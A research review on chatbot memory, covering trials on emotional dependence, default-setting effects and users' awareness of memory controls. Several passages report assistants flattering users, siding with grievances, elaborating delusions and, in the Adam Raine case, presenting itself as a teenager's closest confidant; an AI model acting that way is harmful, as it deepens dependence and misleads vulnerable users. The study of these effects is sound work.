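*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how warm the model was, whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could use the user's past chats. Access to past chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI.

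According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the trial, people whose AI had access to past chats saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, but their social and emotional health was no different. Seeing an assistant as a friend could be an early step towards dependence, or it could just be a reasonable way to describe something that remembers past conversations.

### Why heavy users do worse

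A better-known trial often comes up in this discussion, although it didn't test memory. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whatever their condition.

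We can't conclude from this study that heavy use causes dependence, because the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and people decided how much to chat. For the woman who fell out with her sister, the quarrel is a reason both to use the chatbot more and to feel lonelier, so her use and her loneliness would rise together even if the chatbot had no effect on her. A person who is already dependent will also use the chatbot more, because that is part of what being dependent means.

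*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. Chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection on this broad measure, but it did predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. The influence probably runs in both directions. Following people over time helps establish which change came first, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a quarrel or a lost job, caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

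One experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the conversations themselves. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample size as 12,365. The conversations made people lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and led them to eat more dinners alone. The trial by Fang and colleagues could not have detected such an effect because everyone in it had a chatbot.

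Fréget and colleagues did not vary memory. Participants chose their own tool, and the researchers never saw the conversations, so some people probably had memory on and others had it off. Their outcomes did not include dependence either. The closest measure in the advance plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), is how much money people would want to give up AI for a week. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, so the harm could be consistent across outcomes and still be small for a typical person.

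Their plan does describe a way memory might matter. When users discuss a conflict with the AI, it may side with them and reinforce the grievance instead of helping to repair the relationship. Fréget told Osmonbekov that this could leave someone slightly less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner. An assistant that remembers the grievance could bring it up again on a day when the user would otherwise have let it go. The French trial didn't test this, but the sycophancy experiments make it plausible.

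### How memory could lead to dependence

The simplest proposed explanation is that people become attached to an assistant because they feel it knows them. When it mentions a user's sister unprompted, the user doesn't have to explain who she is and may take the recall for attention. In the five-day trial, people recognized that the chatbot knew them but felt no closer to it as a result, which is evidence against a strong version of this idea. Attachment may take longer to form, or it may depend on what the assistant remembers. Recalling that someone dreads a family wedding probably affects them more than recalling what they said about boundaries in a paid study.

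A second proposal is that memory gives the user and the assistant a shared past. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had labelled as likely written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They argue that a chatbot feels like a partner in a relationship when it responds to what the user says, continues the relationship across conversations, and seems to have a mind of its own. Memory mainly provides the continuity, so a teenager can experience separate chats as one history, and a forgotten detail or an outage can feel like damage to a relationship.

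One user described a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. A third wanted a familiar character back, with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that a model update can make a companion seem like someone else even when the user's account and conversation history are intact. The sense of a shared past therefore depends on the assistant's manner as well as on stored facts, and a memory control affects only the facts.

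These posts can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers selected them partly by searching for words about attachment, distress and overuse. The posters' ages are also uncertain, since the classifier only inferred them. Most of the platforms named in the posts, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer companions or role-play, though some users were talking to ChatGPT. The study also has no comparison group of teenagers whose companions forgot everything. It helps describe how dependence on a companion that remembers feels, but is much less useful for estimating how much of that dependence memory causes.

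Memory also makes it harder to switch assistants. After a year, an assistant may have stored details of a user's work, health and family, while a rival product would start with none. This need not be harmful. Someone who stays with an assistant because it has saved their formatting preferences is simply a loyal customer. They become dependent when they want to leave but can't face explaining everything again. Deleting memory would also mean explaining everything again, which may give the most attached users a reason to refuse that protection. Tools for moving memories to another product would make it easier to leave a company, but they wouldn't make it easier for a user to go back to confiding in a friend.

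### Getting used to asking the AI first

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with how hard it becomes to go back to people for support. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, they argue that seeking support is path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. On their account, people rarely set out to get comfort from an assistant. They ask for help with a tense email, mention how they feel, and get a kinder reply than they expected. The next time something goes wrong, the assistant seems a better option than before. It is also available at 2 a.m., when a friend might be asleep, busy or tired of hearing about the problem.

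Their main evidence comes from the same 981 people that Fang and colleagues studied. At the start and end of the four weeks, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to open-ended conversations, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, which suggests that the shift comes from talking about personal matters and not just from getting used to the software.

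But a changed preference isn't dependence. Someone who discovers that a chatbot helps them calm down may be right to use it more. In the trial's main analysis, the assigned topic also had no significant effect on emotional dependence or socializing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do.

They also say that memory across conversations makes the assistant more familiar and speeds up attachment. Their data can't test this because the trial didn't vary memory. The five-day trial that did vary it found no significant difference in how fast closeness grew. Their description of how people start confiding in an assistant is more persuasive. If it is right, the woman who mentioned her sister while writing to her landlord is a typical case, and people will seldom be using a temporary chat when they make such remarks.

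### What individual cases can show

Some of the public concern about memory comes from individual tragedies, such as that of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his family's testimony to the US Senate, cited by Shi and colleagues, ChatGPT told Raine that his brother had met only the version of Raine he was allowed to see, but that the chatbot had seen everything and was still Raine's friend.

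The case shows that a general-purpose assistant can present itself to a vulnerable teenager as his closest confidant, but not what memory contributed. A model could write those lines from stored notes about him, or near the end of one long conversation with nothing stored. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the full logs and a record of what the memory system had added to the model's context before each reply.

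Press coverage of delusional conversations has the same limits. In these conversations, an assistant accepts a user's false belief, such as having made a world-changing discovery, and helps elaborate it over days or weeks. Some reports linked these conversations to the expansion of ChatGPT's memory in April 2025. The timing is weak evidence because OpenAI released its unusually flattering update the same month, and either change could have made the conversations worse. ChatGPT also has so many users that some would have become delusional after any change to the product. If 1 in 100,000 users developed a delusion each month regardless, that would be 3,000 people among 300 million users, and many of them would probably talk to the chatbot about it.

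A well-documented case could still establish how memory was involved. If a user opened a new chat, said nothing about the discovery, and the assistant brought it up as an established fact, the logs would show that the delusion had carried over through memory. Mao and colleagues produced a mild version of this in experiments in which agents that had saved a user's dubious claim relied on it in most later chats. But a case can't provide a rate, because that requires knowing how often delusional conversations happen among comparable users with memory off.

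### Memory compared with warmth, topic and availability

Warmth has clearer effects on attachment than memory does. Kirk and colleagues varied a model's warmth by adjusting its internal activity to make it more or less likely to joke, claim feelings and show an interest in the user. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points out of 100 and their sense of being understood by about 10. Moderate warmth had a stronger effect than extreme warmth. Reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, rose by less than 3 points.

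The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance. People who discussed emotional topics scored nearly 9 points higher than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

The warm models also became less appealing over time, but not easier to give up. In the first conversation, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose, and rose faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues liken this to the way people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing dependence as it forms, though most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access and some sadness would be normal.

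Repeated contact has an effect apart from memory. In the five-day trial, closeness in the control group rose by about 0.6 points between the first session and the last, while the average difference between the memory and control groups was 0.02. Availability is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared an assistant that people could use at any hour with one they couldn't. But Namvarpour and colleagues placed 1,553 of the teenagers' 3,930 posts in a group about the AI as an always available source of support, and 664 in a group about role-play, identity and memory. The counts show what the teenagers chose to write about, which may not be what made them dependent.

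Memory probably accounts for a small part of whatever dependence a typical user develops over a few weeks. Warmth, emotional topics and repeated use probably account for considerably more, and switching memory off would leave all of those in place. This conclusion is much less secure for the small number of people who become seriously dependent, because the trials mostly report averages. If memory raised closeness by a full point in 2% of users and did nothing to anyone else, the average would rise by 0.02 points. Akbulut and colleagues observed that difference, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. A trial of this size would look much the same whether or not such a group existed, so the result isn't evidence for one. Finding out would probably take a trial that recruits people who already use an assistant heavily for emotional support and varies their memory settings for several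 months.

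## How much do default settings decide what people end up with?

Most people who have memory switched on have it because the maker of their assistant switched it on, so we don't know whether they would have chosen it. Research on pensions, insurance and organ donation suggests that a default can decide the outcome for about half of the people who face it. But the effect varies greatly from case to case, and memory differs from these examples in ways that could make its default either more or less influential.

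### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three causes for the default effect, which *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it requires finding the setting, understanding it and making a decision. Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would lose. Losses tend to weigh more than equal gains, so people may keep an option they would not have asked for.

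Effort, implied recommendation and reluctance to lose what they already have could all lead users to leave memory on. Switching it off takes only a few taps, but users have to think of looking for the setting. Google says memory makes Gemini's answers more relevant, which is close to recommending it, although users who distrust Google may not take it that way. Reluctance to give up memory probably grows with use, since users have more to lose after a year than in the first week, especially where switching memory off also erases it, as in Microsoft's earlier Copilot app.

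Each cause suggests a different remedy, so it matters which is strongest. A reminder with a link to the setting would help if users keep the default because changing it takes effort, but not if they think the company has already chosen what is best for them. If they are reluctant to give up what they already have (the endowment effect), the best time to ask them about memory is before the assistant has stored anything.

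### A pension plan that enrolled people automatically

The best-known field study comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through the employer, had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator. They also had to decide how much of their pay to save and how to divide it among nine funds. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment similar to a savings account. Employees could still choose any other rate or fund.

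In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically unless they opted out. They compared employees who had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Of those hired in the year before the change, 37% had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after. The company dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but this seems to have had almost no effect on participation.

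The default also influenced how much people saved and where the money went. Of the new employees, 61% were saving exactly 3% with all of it in the money market fund, a combination only 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Many of them would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea's figures imply that about 12 in every 100 new employees were saving 3% and would otherwise have joined at a different rate. Most employees who chose for themselves saved at least 6%, so the default probably reduced some people's savings while increasing others'.

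Madrian and Shea found some evidence for each of the three causes. Over the first 15 months, the share of participants who had changed nothing fell from 92% to 57%, which suggests that many had been putting off a tedious decision. Employees hired before the change were never enrolled automatically, but those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined before it. They apparently took the default for new employees as implied advice. The evidence for endowment is weaker. New employees participated at a higher rate than even long-serving colleagues, who had had years to sign up, so being in the plan may have made people value it more.

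Employees who changed one part of the default often left the rest alone. About 30% of the participants who had changed something still had all their savings in the money market fund, compared with about 6% of earlier employees. The woman who fell out with her sister might delete the note about the quarrel but leave on the setting that created the note. Of employees earning less than $20,000 a year, 74% kept the whole default, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000, so an average can understate how much the default affects some groups.

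Later research found that the long-run effect on savings was much smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as early research suggested, gave an average rise in saving of 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when the researchers followed employees for longer and counted the money they lost or withdrew when they left their jobs. Some of this drop is specific to pensions, since departing workers cashed out 42% of their balances. But employees who weren't automatically enrolled also joined the plan or raised their contributions over time, which closed much of the gap between the two groups.

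The same catching up could happen with memory, though perhaps only in one direction. People who start with memory off may turn it on when they get tired of repeating themselves. People who start with it on have no comparable reason to turn it off, because a flattering answer doesn't look like a problem with the memory settings. If so, a default of "off" would lose some of its effect over the years, while a default of "on" would keep most of its effect.

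Choi and colleagues also show that many people reject defaults when they notice and dislike them. In 21 plans that raised contributions every year unless the employee objected, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was about 60% in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. Choi and colleagues suggest that the date of each increase may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample.

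### How large is the effect on average?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering nearly 74,000 people, that compared making an option the default with requiring people to ask for it. The average effect of making it the default was 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, this raised the share of people who ended up with the option by about 27 percentage points.

The results varied so much that this average is a poor forecast for any particular case. The effect was clearly positive in 46 cases, unclear in ten and negative in two, and sampling error could explain only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and better where endorsement or endowment seemed to be involved.

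Surprisingly, the effort needed to switch away from the default made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence, because two raters judged the effort from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies varied it on purpose. None had a difference as large as the one in Chile, where people who wanted to opt out of organ donation once ticked a box and later needed a notarized statement.

The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results, so a review of published studies can exaggerate an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. But in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) later examined a larger collection of studies on nudges, the wider family of design changes that steer people without removing any options. Their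 adjustment cut the estimated average effect of nudges from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group was 0.23.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied other corrections to the same collection and also got averages close to zero. They named defaults as an exception, but they cite the review by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support. But Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the correction method Maier and colleagues used pulls real effects too far towards zero.

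Trials that nobody selected for publication avoid the problem. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the full records of two organizations that test nudges for public bodies. Nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in those trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. These figures cover all kinds of nudges, so they don't estimate the effect of defaults, but they are a good reason to distrust the 27-point figure.

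But publication bias can't explain the 49-point gap that the pension study found within one company, even if results from companies where automatic enrollment made little difference could have gone unpublished. Defaults probably have a large effect in some situations and little in others, so it matters which of these memory resembles.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could use an identifier that let companies follow a person from one app to another, unless the user turned this off in the phone's settings. Apple then required every app to ask first, in a standard box with two answers, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow Tracking", and it withholds the identifier from apps that don't ask.

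Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, used records of billions of advertising slots to measure the change. In the United States, the trackable share of advertising on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, which kept their old rules, the share stayed at about 94%. These are shares of advertising, not people, so heavy app users count for more than light users.

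The 2022 figure of about 17% comes from multiplying four shares. On the last day of March, adults accounted for 93% of the traffic, and 54% of them had not blocked all apps from asking to track them. Apps asked 93% of that group, and 36% of those asked agreed. A year earlier, only 21% of adults had turned tracking off in the settings. By 2022, almost 80% had refused, either by blocking all requests or by saying no to an app (again weighted by advertising). Most of those who refused when asked had probably done nothing about tracking before.

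The 55-point drop can't all be attributed to the default, because Apple reversed the default and introduced the prompt at the same time. The prompt had no answer selected in advance, so inertia can't explain why people who saw it refused. If Apple had changed the old setting to "off" without showing a prompt, few people would have looked for a way to let advertisers track them, and the trackable share might have fallen well below 18%. The 2021 change is better evidence that people had been living with a setting they disliked than of the size of the default effect.

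The wording of the prompt probably contributed as well. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* points out that Apple's prompt asked whether an app could "track" the user across other companies' apps and websites, while its request for its own advertising referred to personalization. In August 2026, Germany's competition authority made Apple's commitments to use neutral prompts binding. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol. Tracking will still require users' consent, so any change in their answers should come from the presentation and not the default.

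This won't isolate the effect of wording, because app publishers also get more room to explain why they want the data and can combine requests. Apple had four months to make the changes, so there are no results yet, but Mobile Dev Memo expects more people to agree. An assistant maker that asked users about memory would also have to choose its wording, because "remember what matters to you" and "keep a profile of you" could describe the same feature and get very different answers.

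### Teenage accounts and automatic reasoning

A default can also protect people. In 2024 Meta began placing teenagers on Instagram in Teen Accounts, which are private and restrict messages and sensitive content unless someone changes the settings. In April 2025 Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept these restrictions. But teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure reflects the permission rule as well as the default. It also leaves out children who gave a false age and got an adult account. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings themselves, would better measure the effect of the default alone.

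Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select one. With GPT-5, OpenAI began choosing for them whether a question needed this. A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. Plus users had a reason to want the stronger models, since they paid for the plan, but before the change 93% of those using ChatGPT on a typical day did not use one.

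Some of the rise may have come from curiosity in launch week, and Altman gave no comparison group. Many users also had simple questions for which the quicker model was fine. Even so, the share of paying users on reasoning models more than tripled within days, and their preferences probably didn't change that fast. To use reasoning, they only had to choose it from a menu in the chat window, which is easier to reach than most memory controls.

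### Does memory fit the pattern?

Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, though they lacked the data to test this. A journalist who discusses a confidential source with an assistant, for example, will probably turn memory off. Most users have less at stake and have probably never formed a view on whether an assistant should keep notes about them, so the default is likely to have a strong effect on what they end up with.

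The defaults that people rejected in large numbers had a visible drawback. An employee whose pension contribution goes up, for example, sees a smaller paycheck on a known date. Memory's possible drawbacks are hard to see and don't arrive on a known date. If the assistant takes the user's side a little too readily about the wedding, she has no other answer to compare it with. She might notice memory when the assistant mentions her sister unprompted, but she could easily take that as a sign that it works well.

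Prompts make people more likely to change their settings, and can also push them towards more memory. Claude shows a notice when it first withholds a sensitive item. The notice is fair to users, who learn about the restriction when it matters, but it also reminds them to switch off the protective default for sensitive topics. Users may therefore abandon that default faster than the general one that keeps memory on.

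The largest difference from Apple's case is that memory benefits the user directly. Tracking mostly helps advertisers, and people who refuse it can use the app much as before. A vegetarian who turns off memory has to mention her diet every time she asks for a recipe. Many people who leave memory on may be happy with it, so the refusal rate for tracking is probably a poor guide to how many would refuse memory.

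Even someone who wants memory may not want it for everything. She might want the assistant to remember recipes and running plans but not want old grievances to influence its advice about her family, and a single switch can't record that difference. Keeping memory on also doesn't mean that she accepts more flattering answers, since she may not know that memory can have this effect.

### How to tell inertia from preference

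The best way to separate the two is to compare similar people who start with opposite defaults. Madrian and Shea mention a natural experiment in car insurance that does this. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with the full right. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, 20% of policies had the full right, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default.

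If drivers in the two states are otherwise alike, about 20% want the full right enough to ask for it, 25% want the cheaper policy enough to ask for it, and the remaining 55% keep their state's default. The same subtraction works for the pension plan and for an organ donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021).

| Choice | Share with it when the default was no | Share with it when the default was yes | Share who followed the default |
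|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the pension plan (Madrian and Shea) | 37% | 86% | 49% |
| Full right to sue (Madrian and Shea) | 20% | 75% | 55% |
| Organ donation (*The Limits of Defaults*) | 42% | 82% | 40% |

The last column shows how many people the default decided for, but not what those people wanted. In the organ donation experiment, a third group had to answer with nothing selected in advance, and 79% of them agreed to donate. This suggests that of the 40 people in every 100 who followed the default, about 37 would have said yes if asked. The default still decided what happened to them, but a default of "yes" matched what most of them would have chosen.

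Suppose 90% of users have memory on when that is the default, and 30% do when the default is off. The default then determines the setting for 60 people in every 100. If 80% say yes to memory when they have to answer a neutral question, about 50 of those 60 wanted it, and having it on by default suits most people. If only 40% say yes, about 10 of the 60 wanted it, and having it on by default goes against the wishes of most of the 60. A company that knew only that 90% of its users had memory on could not tell which case it was in.

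Companies that make assistants already have data that could partly show how much defaults matter. If ChatGPT's memory defaults still differ between the European Union and elsewhere, as BGR reported in 2025, OpenAI can compare the share of users with memory on in each region. But Europeans and Americans may have different attitudes to privacy. Kraft and colleagues found that responses to the same Apple prompt varied widely across 19 countries, with trackable advertising falling by about 24 percentage points in Indonesia and by 59 in the most affected country. Any difference between regions would therefore partly reflect the users as well as the defaults.

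Claude's work accounts allow a better comparison, because memory is off by default in older organizations and on by default in most of those created since October 31, 2026. The pension study used nearly the same design, but with hiring dates instead of account creation dates. Anthropic could compare organizations created shortly before and after the change, once both groups had used Claude for the same number of months. It would have to exclude organizations whose owners had disabled memory and members who had carried over an earlier choice.

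Following both groups over time would also help. If more and more of the people who started with memory off turned it on, while few who started with it on turned it off, that would suggest users come to want memory once they know the product. It would be weaker evidence that they want its effects on advice, which are harder to notice. As of early December 2026, no maker appears to have published the share of users who have memory on under either default, or the results of asking users to choose with no option preselected.

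## Do people find, understand and use memory controls?

Makers of assistants haven't released usage figures, so the evidence on memory controls comes from donated chat logs, interviews and surveys. The woman who complained to her landlord would have to take five steps to keep the note about her sister out of the wedding question. She would have to know that her assistant keeps notes, find the page that lists them, understand what each control does, use the right one, and check again after later conversations, because the assistant keeps adding notes. If 70% of the people who reached each step completed it, only about 17% would complete all five.

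### Who writes the notes

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Sixty-five of the histories contained a total of 2,050 saved memories. The researchers searched the user's message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request.

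*What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) is a larger analysis, covering 12,112 memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. Only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) puts the share at 4.6% of 7,051 memories, apparently from the same donors, since it also has 766 users. The share therefore depends on how researchers identify a request, but it is below 5% in all three analyses. These analyses cover only ChatGPT's older saved memories. OpenAI's current system doesn't need a request, so users probably ask for an even smaller share of what ChatGPT remembers now.

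About 65% of the memories in Garimella's analysis contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But 84 memories from 46 users were highly sensitive, covering subjects such as addiction, domestic violence and mental-health crises. Another 703 identified someone other than the user, such as a child, an ex-partner or a coworker. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the memories in their sample described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal.

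Garimella also looked for signs of dependence among the 577 users who had at least three memories. The memories of 46 users (8%) suggested that they depended on ChatGPT for mental-health support and used it as a substitute for therapy. The memories of 60 (10%) suggested that they relied on it for relationship advice. These figures are rough, because the language model GPT-5 assigned the labels, and Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that may contain errors. The labels were also based only on memories that another model had written, and the users themselves weren't asked. A user whose memories mention nightly conversations about anxiety could be dependent, or could be unable to afford a therapist and glad of the help.

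The way researchers label memories can greatly change their results. Garimella counted 23 memories as medical records, while Zaman and Hoque found health disclosures in 41% of memories from what seem to be the same users. Zaman and Hoque included details such as age, gender or occupation when these gave context to a health question, and such details made up most of the disclosures.

Nearly all memories in the logs were created without any decision by the user, so anyone who objects to one has to find out about it afterwards. But the 96% is not evidence that users object to what ChatGPT writes. A user who mentions that she is vegetarian may be pleased that the assistant has noted it. Web browsers also record page visits without asking, and most people would be annoyed if they had to approve each entry. To measure objections, researchers would have to show people their own memories and count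 how many they wanted to delete.

### Knowing that memory exists

Some people don't know that their assistant has a lasting memory they could control. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students in their twenties, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. A substantial group believed that it lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought that their chats went into the model's training data. The belief closest to the truth, held by some, was that the system summarized chats and selected what to keep. Several said they had no idea how it worked, and one was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function at all.

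Users who think every new chat starts from nothing have no reason to look for a memory setting, and they may speak more freely. That belief was correct until recently, so people who learned to use assistants in 2023 could easily still hold it.

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it remembered about them. They asked for memory that was easier to see and control, but they also thought memory helped build a relationship with the assistant. Their surprise is better evidence that they hadn't known what was stored than that they wanted memory turned off.

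These groups are small, and we can't infer from them what share of all users is unaware. The donated logs suggest that awareness is well above zero, since 25 of the 80 people Dash and colleagues studied had asked ChatGPT at least once to save or forget something. But these were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and even so, most had never made such a request.

ChatGPT's "memory updated" notice may not reliably alert users when it saves a memory. Zaman and Hoque couldn't tell from the donated logs how often users saw the notice, but when they tried the feature themselves, it did not appear every time ChatGPT saved a memory. Users might also ignore it while concentrating on a task, such as writing a letter.

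### Finding the settings page

According to Garimella's directions, ChatGPT users who want to see their saved memories have to click on their name, then open Settings, Personalization, Memory and Manage memories. None of these steps is hard, but people seem to think of other protections first. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, participants used a simulated chatbot that offered the option to disable memory. Before using it, three participants mentioned temporary chats, two mentioned deleting chat histories and two mentioned opting out of training. Disabling memory came up only afterwards. This suggests that showing people the control at the right moment can help, although mentioning an option to a researcher is easier than using it at home.

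No large survey seems to have measured how many people know about memory settings. The nearest substitute, *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. Of these, 49% knew they could delete their chat history, but only 29% knew they could opt out of having their chats used for training. Awareness of memory settings might be higher, because users can notice that an assistant remembers things when it brings up a sister they mentioned in an earlier chat, whereas training has no visible effect on their chats.

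### What people think the controls do

*Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the controls in Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi. The researchers used a walkthrough, a method in which experts work through an app screen by screen and try every option. They presented the study at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, but did the walkthrough between November 2024 and January 2025, so many of the details are out of date. At that time, only ChatGPT and Gemini had a memory feature of the kind discussed here.

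Two of the problems they found are still relevant. Users could correct or delete a memory, but they could not know in advance whether a remark would create one. They also had to delete a conversation and its memories separately. ChatGPT showed a warning about this when users deleted a chat, but someone who dismissed it could reasonably believe that the remark was gone.

Li and colleagues also question typed commands, such as telling the assistant to forget something, which are easier than searching through menus but ambiguous. If the woman types "forget what I said about my sister", she might mean the quarrel, everything about the sister, or only what she wrote that day, and the system has to infer which. The walkthrough involved no ordinary users, so it shows where people could go wrong but not how often they do.

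The UK survey gives some idea of how often people misunderstand similar controls. Malki and colleagues showed participants mock-ups of three privacy features and asked what each would do. Just over half (54%) correctly said that opting out of training applies only to future use of their data. Another 36% overestimated the opt-out, thinking it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing. About 43% overestimated the effect of deleting their chats, expecting it to remove what the model had learned from them within days.

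People can also overestimate what they would lose by turning memory off. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) kept it on to avoid re-entering a prompt for several tasks in the same chat. In ChatGPT that would work just as well with memory off, because the model still reads the current conversation. Another participant feared that the chatbot would do the task worse without memory. That may be true for some tasks, but people can't know without trying it.

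Even people who understand deletion may doubt that it works. One student interviewed by Zhang and colleagues accepted that he could delete a memory from the app but was skeptical that it would disappear from the company's database. This is a serious privacy concern, but it matters less for sycophancy, because a stored copy can't affect the assistant's replies unless the assistant reads it. Someone who doesn't bother to delete a memory because the company may keep a copy could therefore miss a chance to reduce sycophancy.

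### How many people act

Surveys mostly cover deleting chats and opting out of training. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each person saw four of nine controls, so the percentage for each control is a share of the people who saw it. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American users recruited through social media and acquaintances, and asked about their intentions.

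| Survey | Action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malki and colleagues, UK | Had deleted chat history | 31% |
| Malki and colleagues, UK | Had opted out of training | 7% |
| Kwesi and colleagues, US | Had deleted a conversation | 46% |
| Kwesi and colleagues, US | Had deleted an account and its data | 25% |
| Kwesi and colleagues, US | Had opted out of training | 14% |
| Gumusel and colleagues, US | Said they were likely to review or adjust privacy settings | 41% |

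The share of people who follow through will probably be lower than the share who said they were likely to, because saying "likely" in a survey takes no effort. Another 29% said they were unlikely to do it. The other figures rely on people's memory and honesty, and people who join online survey panels may be more comfortable with settings than the average user.

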